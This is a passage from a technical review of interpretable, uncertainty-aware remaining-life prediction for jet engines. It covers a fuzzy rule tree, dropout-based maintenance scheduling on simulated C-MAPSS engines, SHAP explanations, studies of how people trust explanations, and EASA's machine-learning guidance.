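2. A fixed formula converts these losses into a damage value between 0 and 1 for each component.
3. Further rules combine the component values into one damage value for each of the engine's two shafts, or spools.
4. A final set of rules converts the two shaft values into remaining life.

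One rule in the first step concerns the high-pressure compressor. If the temperature at its outlet is high, the pressure in the bypass duct is low and the pressure at the burner outlet is medium, the compressor's efficiency has changed by −0.00186, a loss of about 0.19%.

Suppose the temperature counts as 80% high and 20% medium, and both pressures fit the rule completely. The rule then gets a weight of 0.8, and the corresponding rule for a medium temperature gets 0.2. If that second rule gives −0.00100, the estimate is

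0.8 × (−0.00186) + 0.2 × (−0.00100) = −0.00169.

Each set has 27 rules, but at most eight apply at once, because each reading can belong to no more than two neighbouring categories. An engineer could therefore check the calculation by hand.

The second step compares this loss with the losses of training engines in which the same part was wearing out. Damage is 0 for the mildest tenth of those losses, 0.5 at the median and 1 for the worst tenth, and it rises gradually in between. If the mildest tenth ended at −0.0005 and the median were −0.0040, a loss of −0.00169 would give a damage of 0.17. The compressor's damage is the larger of its efficiency damage and its flow damage.

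The third step combines this value with the damage to the high-pressure turbine, which is on the same shaft. In the last step, the estimate is longest when both shafts have zero damage and falls to zero flights when either shaft has a damage value of 1. Between these limits, more damage never lengthens the estimate.

The limit for a damage value of 1 will sometimes be too strict. By definition, a tenth of the records from wearing training engines reach it, and some of those records come from before an engine's last flight. The tree can therefore predict zero remaining flights for an engine that has a few left, even when the health estimates are correct.

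The tree has 411 rules and 333 free parameters. A single set of rules covering all 13 sensors would need 3¹³ rules, or about 1.6 million.

### Why the health rules come first

Henry and colleagues first set 270 of the 333 parameters by fitting the health rules to the component conditions recorded by the simulator. They then freeze these rules and fit only the other 63 parameters to remaining life. Without the freeze, training could turn a value labelled "compressor efficiency" into a general countdown to failure, as happened with the fan concept.

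Protecting the labels reduces accuracy. When the researchers replaced the fixed damage formula with one fitted to remaining life, the RMSE on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles. They estimate that protection adds about 1.3 cycles of error. Their comparison of the two versions on the same 11 engines gives a larger increase of 2.14 cycles, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.34. Neither figure includes the error added by freezing the health rules, because the test changed only the damage formula.

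On the data set's own test engines, the protected tree had an RMSE of 8.44 cycles for the 10 engines with several faults and 11.51 for all 39. Henry and colleagues did not run an opaque model with the same engines, inputs and cap, so these results do not show how much less accurate the tree is than such a model. Forest and colleagues used a different set of test engines, so the errors they report are not comparable.

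The tree is simple enough for a computer to prove properties such as "more damage never lengthens the estimate", but Henry and colleagues have not done this. Such a proof would show that the tree's estimates are logically consistent, but not that its damage measurements are correct.

### Whether a readable rule is a correct diagnosis

To find out which parts the tree can diagnose, Henry and colleagues tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each health estimate. On engines kept out of training, they checked whether the estimate followed the simulated wear and whether it stayed low when the part was healthy but something on the other shaft was wearing out. The last column of the table shows the average false reading in the second check, as a share of the average reading when the part itself was wearing.

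| Health estimate | Rank correlation with simulated wear | False reading from wear on the other shaft |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure compressor, efficiency | 0.77 | 26% |
| High-pressure compressor, flow | 0.71 | 34% |
| High-pressure turbine, flow | 0.72 | 40% |
| Low-pressure turbine, efficiency | 0.77 | 46% |
| High-pressure turbine, efficiency | 0.74 | 50% |
| Low-pressure turbine, flow | 0.90 | 58% |
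| Fan | 0.44–0.72 | 60–85% |
| Low-pressure compressor | 0.48–0.70 | 68–89% |

The estimate for the low-pressure turbine's flow follows the simulated wear most closely, but it also gives a large false reading when the fault is on the other shaft. A rule that reports flow loss in this turbine is easy to read, but a mechanic who opened the turbine because of it might find nothing wrong. Henry and colleagues consider only three estimates reliable enough for diagnosis: the two for the high-pressure compressor and the one for the low-pressure turbine's efficiency. They acknowledge that even the scores for these three are optimistic, because each comes from the best of 286 combinations.

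They did not test whether the tree can tell apart two parts on the same shaft, so a mechanic could not rely on it to choose between the high-pressure compressor and the high-pressure turbine.

No combination of sensors met both criteria for the fan or the low-pressure compressor. When Henry and colleagues trained without the engines that had only fan wear, the RMSE on those engines was 19.59 cycles, compared with about 10 to 13 for the other groups. The tree detected only part of the damage and overestimated the remaining life.

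This limit may come from the tree's inputs rather than the fan. The concept embedding model labelled fan wear correctly 95% of the time. It received 14 sensor signals and four flight conditions from the whole flight, whereas each of the tree's health estimates uses three cruise averages. Its task was also easier in one respect because each of its engines had only one worn part.

On real engines, the tree would need even more detailed labels than a concept bottleneck model, since it learns from the exact loss of efficiency and flow on every flight. Inspections don't supply those figures, so an airline would have to calculate them from the sensor readings with a physical model, and different patterns of wear can produce nearly the same readings. The correction for flight conditions also needs to change before anyone uses the tree in service, because it relies on the first fifth of each engine's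 life, and nobody knows how long that is until the engine has failed.

### Uncertainty in readable models

None of these studies reports a tested uncertainty range for remaining life. Kraus and Feuerriegel use variational inference to estimate a distribution for each coefficient. For example, the coefficient for corrected core speed is −22.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. That standard deviation measures uncertainty about the coefficient, assuming the formula is right, not how far the life estimate could be wrong. Forest and colleagues' models output a value between 0 and 1 for each concept but only a single number for remaining life.

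The fuzzy tree also gives a single number. Henry and colleagues suggest treating an estimate as unreliable if the damage value stops rising. On a real engine, however, the value could also stop rising because the wear has slowed or a mechanic has fixed the problem.

Conformal prediction could add intervals to any of these models. But its guarantee applies only on average, so the tree's intervals could still be far too narrow for engines whose fan wear the tree cannot detect.

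## Deciding when to take a machine out of service

Suppose an engine has an estimated 40 cycles left. The repair shop has a free slot today, and the next one is 30 cycles away. The planner needs to know how likely the engine is to fail before then. If the predictive distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 5.7 cycles, the probability is about 4%. If the standard deviation is 10 cycles, it is about 16%.

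Whether to accept that risk depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a failure in service costs 20 times as much as removing the engine early. If early removal costs 1, waiting costs 20 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its expected cost is 20p, so waiting is cheaper only if p is below 5%. With the narrow distribution, the expected cost of waiting is 0.8, so the planner should wait. With the wide one, it is 3.2, so the planner should remove the engine today. A planner who saw only the estimate of 40 could not tell the two cases apart.

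The decision changes at a standard deviation of 6.1 cycles, so a small error in the predicted uncertainty can reverse it. If the network predicts 5.7 cycles but 6.5 would match its errors, the real probability of failure is about 6%, which is above the threshold. An error in the mean can have a larger effect. If the mean should have been 35 instead of 40, with the standard deviation still 5.7, the probability is 19%. Good calibration on average doesn't rule out such mistakes, because this decision depends only on the lower tail of the distribution.

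Dividing one cost by another is reasonable for a pump whose failure stops a production line. If a failure could kill people, the operator would first have to put a price on a death, and the money saved by keeping an engine in service longer doesn't go to the passengers who bear the risk. The rule also allows any risk if the saving is large enough. An airline that kept 100 engines in service, each with a 4% risk of failure, should expect four failures. It would be safer to set a maximum probability of failure first and compare costs only among the removal dates that meet it.

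A very strict maximum failure risk is hard to verify, however. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 engines a one in 100,000 chance of failing before its maintenance slot, and none fails. That outcome has a probability of about 99% if the model is right and about 90% if the true risk is ten times higher, so it hardly helps distinguish the two cases.

### Planning replacements for a simulated fleet

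Salinas-Camus and colleagues point out that the purpose of a prediction is to support a later decision. In *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics*, Mitici, de Pater and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on 568 simulated C-MAPSS engines and used its predictions to schedule replacements for 141 others.

The network uses Monte Carlo dropout with a dropout rate of one half. It makes 1,000 passes for each engine, and each of the 1,000 estimates gets a probability of 0.001. The planner then chooses the waiting time t with the lowest expected cost per cycle:

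[50 × P(t) + 10 × (1 − P(t))] / expected cycles of use,

where P(t) is the probability that the engine fails before it has flown another t cycles. A planned replacement costs 10 and a replacement after a failure costs 50. The expected cycles of use include those the engine has already flown, so waiting spreads the cost of the replacement over more flights.

Suppose a planned replacement costs 10 units and a failure costs 50. An engine has flown 100 cycles and has a 14% chance of failing within the next five. Replacing it now costs 10/100 = 0.10 per cycle. Waiting five cycles has an expected cost of 50 × 0.14 + 10 × 0.86 = 15.6 over about 104.7 cycles, or 0.15 per cycle, so the planner should replace it now.

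In one of the researchers' real examples, an FD001 engine had flown 162 cycles and had 125 left. The average estimate was 113.7 cycles, and the 99% interval ran from 83 to 144. The planner chose to replace the engine after 83 more cycles, the bottom of the interval. In most of their examples, it chose a date close to this lower limit.

The date is so early because waiting saves little compared with the cost of a failure. After 245 cycles, one more cycle reduces the cost per cycle by about 0.4%. But if just one of the 1,000 passes predicts failure in that cycle, the expected cost rises by 0.001 × 40 = 0.04, which is also 0.4% of 10. The planner therefore sets the date at about the cycle where the first few passes predict failure.

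This makes the decision depend on roughly the five lowest of 1,000 estimates. Mitici and colleagues tested the calibration of the distributions, but mainly nearer the middle. On the 141 engines, the 90% intervals contained the true remaining life 82% to 90% of the time, depending on the subset. Even a 95% interval leaves out 25 estimates at each end, so checking its coverage is a weak test of the lowest five. Mitici and colleagues also did not test how errors in the stated uncertainty would change the costs or the number of failures.

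One FD002 engine had 55 cycles left, but the average estimate was 93, and all 1,000 passes gave estimates between 62 and 123. The planner scheduled its replacement after 65 cycles, ten cycles too late. The model gave zero probability of failure during the next 61 cycles, so the expected cost of failure over that period was zero, however expensive a failure would be. Neither a higher cost for failure nor a strict limit on its probability would therefore have prevented the mistake.

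About 40 cycles before the failure, new readings corrected the mistake by moving the planned date back to before the engine's limit. Across all 141 engines, some of the dates planned with 75 or 50 cycles remaining fell after the failure, but every date planned with 25 remaining was at least ten days before it. Frequent updates therefore protect against a temporary error, provided that the estimate recovers while a repair slot is still available. This may not hold for other models, because the Bayesian networks in Basora and colleagues' benchmark became less well calibrated just before failure.

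### What the savings compare

Mitici and colleagues also simulated a fleet of 50 engines for 10 years, each flying once a day. Each engine had a repair slot every 10 to 20 days, and the shop could replace one engine a day. The airline could use an extra slot on any day for an additional cost of 10. Every 10 days, the planner received new predictions and made a new schedule for the next 50 days.

For one engine, the first available slot was 24 days away, and the model gave a 7.7% chance of failure before then. The planner accepted that risk. Ten days later, the probability of failure before the same slot had risen to 26.5%, and the planner paid for an extra slot to replace the engine immediately. (The researchers give the expected cost of failure in the first case as 7.7, but 50 × 0.077 is 3.85. Both figures are below the extra slot's cost of 10, so the choice is the same.)

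The ten-year simulation ran 10,000 times and compared three strategies. The first used the network's predictions. The second used only the engine's age and the lifetimes of the 568 training engines. The third used the actual failure dates, supplied in advance.

| Strategy | Failures in ten years | Extra slots in ten years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | about 62 | fewer than 1 | highest |
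| Network's predictions | 0.003 | about 30 | 53% below age only |
| Known failure dates | 0 | fewer than 1 | 14% below the network's predictions |

The figure of 0.003 comes from 26 failures in 10,000 simulations. It is less precise than it looks because all the simulations draw on the same 141 engines. More runs reduce the random variation from repair slots and the choice of engines, but they do not show what would happen with an engine new to the network.

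The 53% saving shows the value of sensor readings for these simulated engines, since the age-only strategy does not use them. To show the value of a predictive distribution as well, the researchers would have needed a fourth strategy that subtracted a fixed safety margin from the network's average estimate.

Their worked examples, which give the chosen waiting time for four engines at five points in each engine's life, suggest that such a strategy might do almost as well. A rule that subtracted 31 cycles from the average estimate, and replaced the engine at once if the result was zero or less, would have come within three cycles of the planner's choice in 18 of the 20 cases. In the worst case it would have been nine cycles later. The width of the distributions varied too little to affect most decisions.

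A distribution would be more useful if its width varied greatly between engines, as in the example with standard deviations of 5.7 and 10. The researchers could test how much the planning depends on calibration by halving every estimate's distance from the average and rerunning the simulation, which would need no new engines or training. Most replacements would then come about 15 cycles later, and the researchers could measure the harm from overconfidence by counting the extra failures.

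The effect of other costs should also be tested, which Mitici and colleagues leave to future work. In this study, a failure costs only five times as much as a planned replacement. A higher failure cost would move the replacement dates earlier, but no earlier than the lowest estimate, because the model assigns zero probability to failure before that point.

### What a SHAP plot can add

A SHAP plot can show a planner what to check, and the result of that check can change the probability of failure. The plot alone does not change it. If an engine has a 16% chance of failing before the next maintenance slot, the chance is still 16% after the planner learns that exhaust temperature accounts for most of the low estimate of remaining life.

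Suppose the planner is about to remove the engine with the 16% risk, at a cost of 1. SHAP attributes most of the low estimate to the exhaust temperature, so a mechanic can check that sensor without having to check all the others. The mechanic thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is reading too high. If it is, the engine has plenty of life left and can stay in service at almost no risk. Checking the sensor first leads to a removal only four times in five, so the expected cost falls from 1 to 0.8, and the check is worth doing if it costs less than a fifth of an early removal.

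For this purpose the SHAP values should be interventional. The planner should also replace the suspect temperature with a plausible one and rerun the model. If the estimate hardly changes, a faulty sensor would not affect the decision and does not need to be checked.

SHAP is less reliable for choosing which part to inspect. The sensor with the largest attribution may be far from the fault, and researchers have rarely compared attributions with what mechanics found. A planner could still use the plot to decide the order of inspections that will take place anyway, since a wrong guess then wastes only some time.

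An explanation can also give a reason to reject a prediction, for example if the estimate comes mostly from a physically impossible reading. Rejecting a prediction of long life means bringing the engine in early, which wastes some of its usable life. Rejecting a prediction of imminent failure requires much stronger evidence, because it keeps in service an engine that may be about to fail. An odd-looking SHAP plot would not be enough reason to ignore such a warning, though it would justify an inspection.

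Most SHAP plots explain the average estimate of remaining life, but the planner's decision depends on the chance of failure before the next maintenance slot. Suppose one reading leaves the average at 40 cycles but widens the standard deviation from 5.7 to 10. Its SHAP value is zero for the average, but 12 percentage points for the probability of failure within 30 cycles, which rises from 4% to 16%. SHAP values for that probability are more useful to a planner deciding whether to wait, and KernelSHAP can calculate them in the same way as those for the average.

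### How people use explanations

Engineers who don't work with machine learning may find SHAP plots hard to read. The doctoral thesis *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026) presents a way to turn the plots into sentences and diagrams. Its case studies include a gas-turbine power plant, the gearbox of a boiler feed pump and wear in a pump's thrust bearing. For the bearing, the diagrams show the explanation on the pump's performance curve, which engineers already know.

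Amin checked the pump explanations against the affinity laws, which relate a pump's flow, pressure and power to its speed. Agreement with these laws is encouraging, but the check tests the model and the explanation together, so a faithful explanation of a flawed model would fail it. The check also doesn't measure whether engineers make better decisions after reading the explanations, which would require an experiment with people.

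The closest experiment is Senoner and colleagues' trial of heat maps with Siemens factory workers. It did not test prognostics, and the workers could check a product by eye, which a planner cannot do with an estimate of engine life.

Their second experiment shows that an explanation can make people trust a wrong output. Radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate overall than those who didn't, but they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions (50.8% against 57.7%). The same pattern could be expensive in maintenance. Suppose planners review 100 predictions, ten of which would lead to a failure in service if nobody overruled them. At the radiologists' rates, about 4.2 failures would occur without explanations and 4.9 with them. Suppose the explanations also cut needless early removals from 12 to 6.

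The planners would then make about 11 wrong decisions instead of 16, which would look like an improvement in an experiment that measured only accuracy. But if a failure costs 20 times as much as an early removal, the total cost would rise from 97 to 104.

Simulated engines would allow a better experiment because their failure dates are known. Researchers could randomly assign maintenance planners to see an estimate alone, an estimate with an interval, or an estimate with an interval and a SHAP plot. The cases would need to include wrong estimates with convincing explanations. Scoring each decision by its cost would show whether the explanation helped. A fourth group, given randomly generated explanations, would show whether people respond to the content or just to seeing a plot.

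### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

Salinas-Camus and colleagues cite the EU's data-protection law as a reason to make prognostic models interpretable, because it gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect their lives. Deciding to remove an engine rarely involves personal data, so aviation safety rules are more relevant.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which gives guidance to companies that may later apply for approval of an AI system. According to the paper, developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need explanations of how a system works, while the people who use its outputs, including maintenance engineers, need explanations of how it reached a particular result.

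EASA asks for special explanations when AI helps people choose between options (Level 1B), but not when it only enhances information without changing how people work (Level 1A). A model that recommends when to remove an engine would probably belong to Level 1B.

The guidance contains 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19. The table lists those most relevant to estimates of engine life. The illustrative examples in the last column do not come from the guidance.

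| Objective | What the developer should do | Example for an engine |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-03 | Document the explanation methods | Name the type of SHAP and the background engines |
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in the output | Give an interval with each estimate |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the specified range and distribution | Flag a shaft speed of zero while fuel is flowing |
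| EXP-12 | Provide explanations that help users judge whether a decision is appropriate | Point to a reading that a mechanic can check |
| EXP-16 | Let users request more detail | Show individual sensors behind a group's SHAP value |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Test whether the highlighted readings drive the estimate |
| EXP-18 | Train users to handle warnings about inputs or confidence | Write a procedure for very wide intervals |

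None of the 19 objectives mentions SHAP or Bayesian deep learning. For EXP-03, EASA lists saliency maps, visualized activations and local approximation (the approach behind LIME), but says these examples are illustrative and mainly suited to image recognition. They come from *CoDANN II*, EASA's 2021 report with the company Daedalean. The report's detailed example is a system for spotting other aircraft. For EXP-12, EASA suggests that an explanation could include the weight given to each factor, which is close to what SHAP provides.

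EXP-04 allows confidence to come from either measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. An ensemble, a Bayesian network or conformal prediction could all meet it. It sets no standard for calibration, so an overconfident interval would also count as an indication of confidence. EXP-07 adds that the system should monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level, but that check uses the same stated confidence and will raise no alarm if the network gives a wrong prediction with high confidence.

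The input monitoring in EXP-05 would have detected the null readings on the Angsi gas turbine. It might not detect unfamiliar wear like that in Basora and colleagues' benchmark, because a monitor that uses only the sensor readings has the same limitation as the networks.

EXP-17 is probably the hardest objective to meet. EASA describes an anticipated way to comply with many of the others, but not with this one. A developer would have to alter individual readings, retrain the network and, where the fault is known, compare the explanation with the damage, because checking that SHAP values add up correctly would not be enough.

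EASA also treats explanations as secondary to what it calls learning assurance, the evidence that a developer chose suitable data, trained the model properly and tested it under the conditions in which it will operate. The regulator considers explainability impractical without this evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing software standards are insufficient because they are designed for software developed from written requirements, while a network's behaviour comes largely from its training data.

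This order of priorities makes sense for engine life, because a faithful explanation of a network trained on unsuitable engines would still describe an unsuitable model. The guidance similarly warns that models that learn to imitate a physical simulation are "another step away from reality", and it asks developers to establish how accurate the original simulation is. A life-prediction network trained on C-MAPSS predicts failure dates instead of reproducing the simulator's calculations, but it also inherits the simulator's errors.

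According to the same guidance, a long explanation may take more attention than the user can spare in an urgent situation, but a very short one may leave the user unable to understand the output. Maintenance planners usually have hours or days, so they could use more detail than a pilot. EASA also notes that trust depends on the user's experience and the system's past reliability, as well as on explanations.

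### Proposals under discussion in 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The agency wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and intends it as a common framework for different areas of aviation. A second proposal is to connect this framework to the rules for each area. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it would follow in 2026. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not include the second one among its recent work.

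In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the paper to systems that learn by trial and error, systems based on symbols and rules, and advanced automation in which a person may not be present. The fuzzy tree for engine life is closer to the rule-based systems than to the neural networks that the second issue covers.

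According to statements from the agency in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, NPA 2025-07 would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function can be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. An airline could still retrain an engine-life model after new failures, but it would have to do so offline and document the change. It should then recheck the explanations, since retraining can change them.

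The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in Halldale's article. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses, including maintenance, if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. SHAP might not meet this standard, because it does not show the steps between the inputs and the output. A model with readable steps, such as the fuzzy tree, would come closer to meeting it, although its diagnosis could still be wrong.

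### When a prediction replaces an inspection

How much evidence an airline needs depends on how it uses the prediction. EASA proposes that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organization relies on an output for a safety-related task without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

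Suppose an airline inspects a compressor every 500 flights. It could keep those inspections and use a model to trigger extra ones. If the model overestimates the compressor's life, the airline loses an early warning but still inspects the compressor on schedule. If the airline instead uses the model to skip a scheduled inspection, the same error removes the check that might have found the fault. Under the proposed principle, skipping inspections would require much stronger evidence than adding them.

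To justify skipping the inspection, the airline would want to show that the model misses no more faults than the inspectors do. If inspectors miss 5% of worn compressors, the test would need at least 59 independent faults, even if the model caught them all, to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. Few operators have that many recorded failures of one component. Simulated faults could make up the shortfall only to the extent that the simulation reproduces how real compressors wear, which neither a SHAP plot nor a narrow uncertainty interval can establish.
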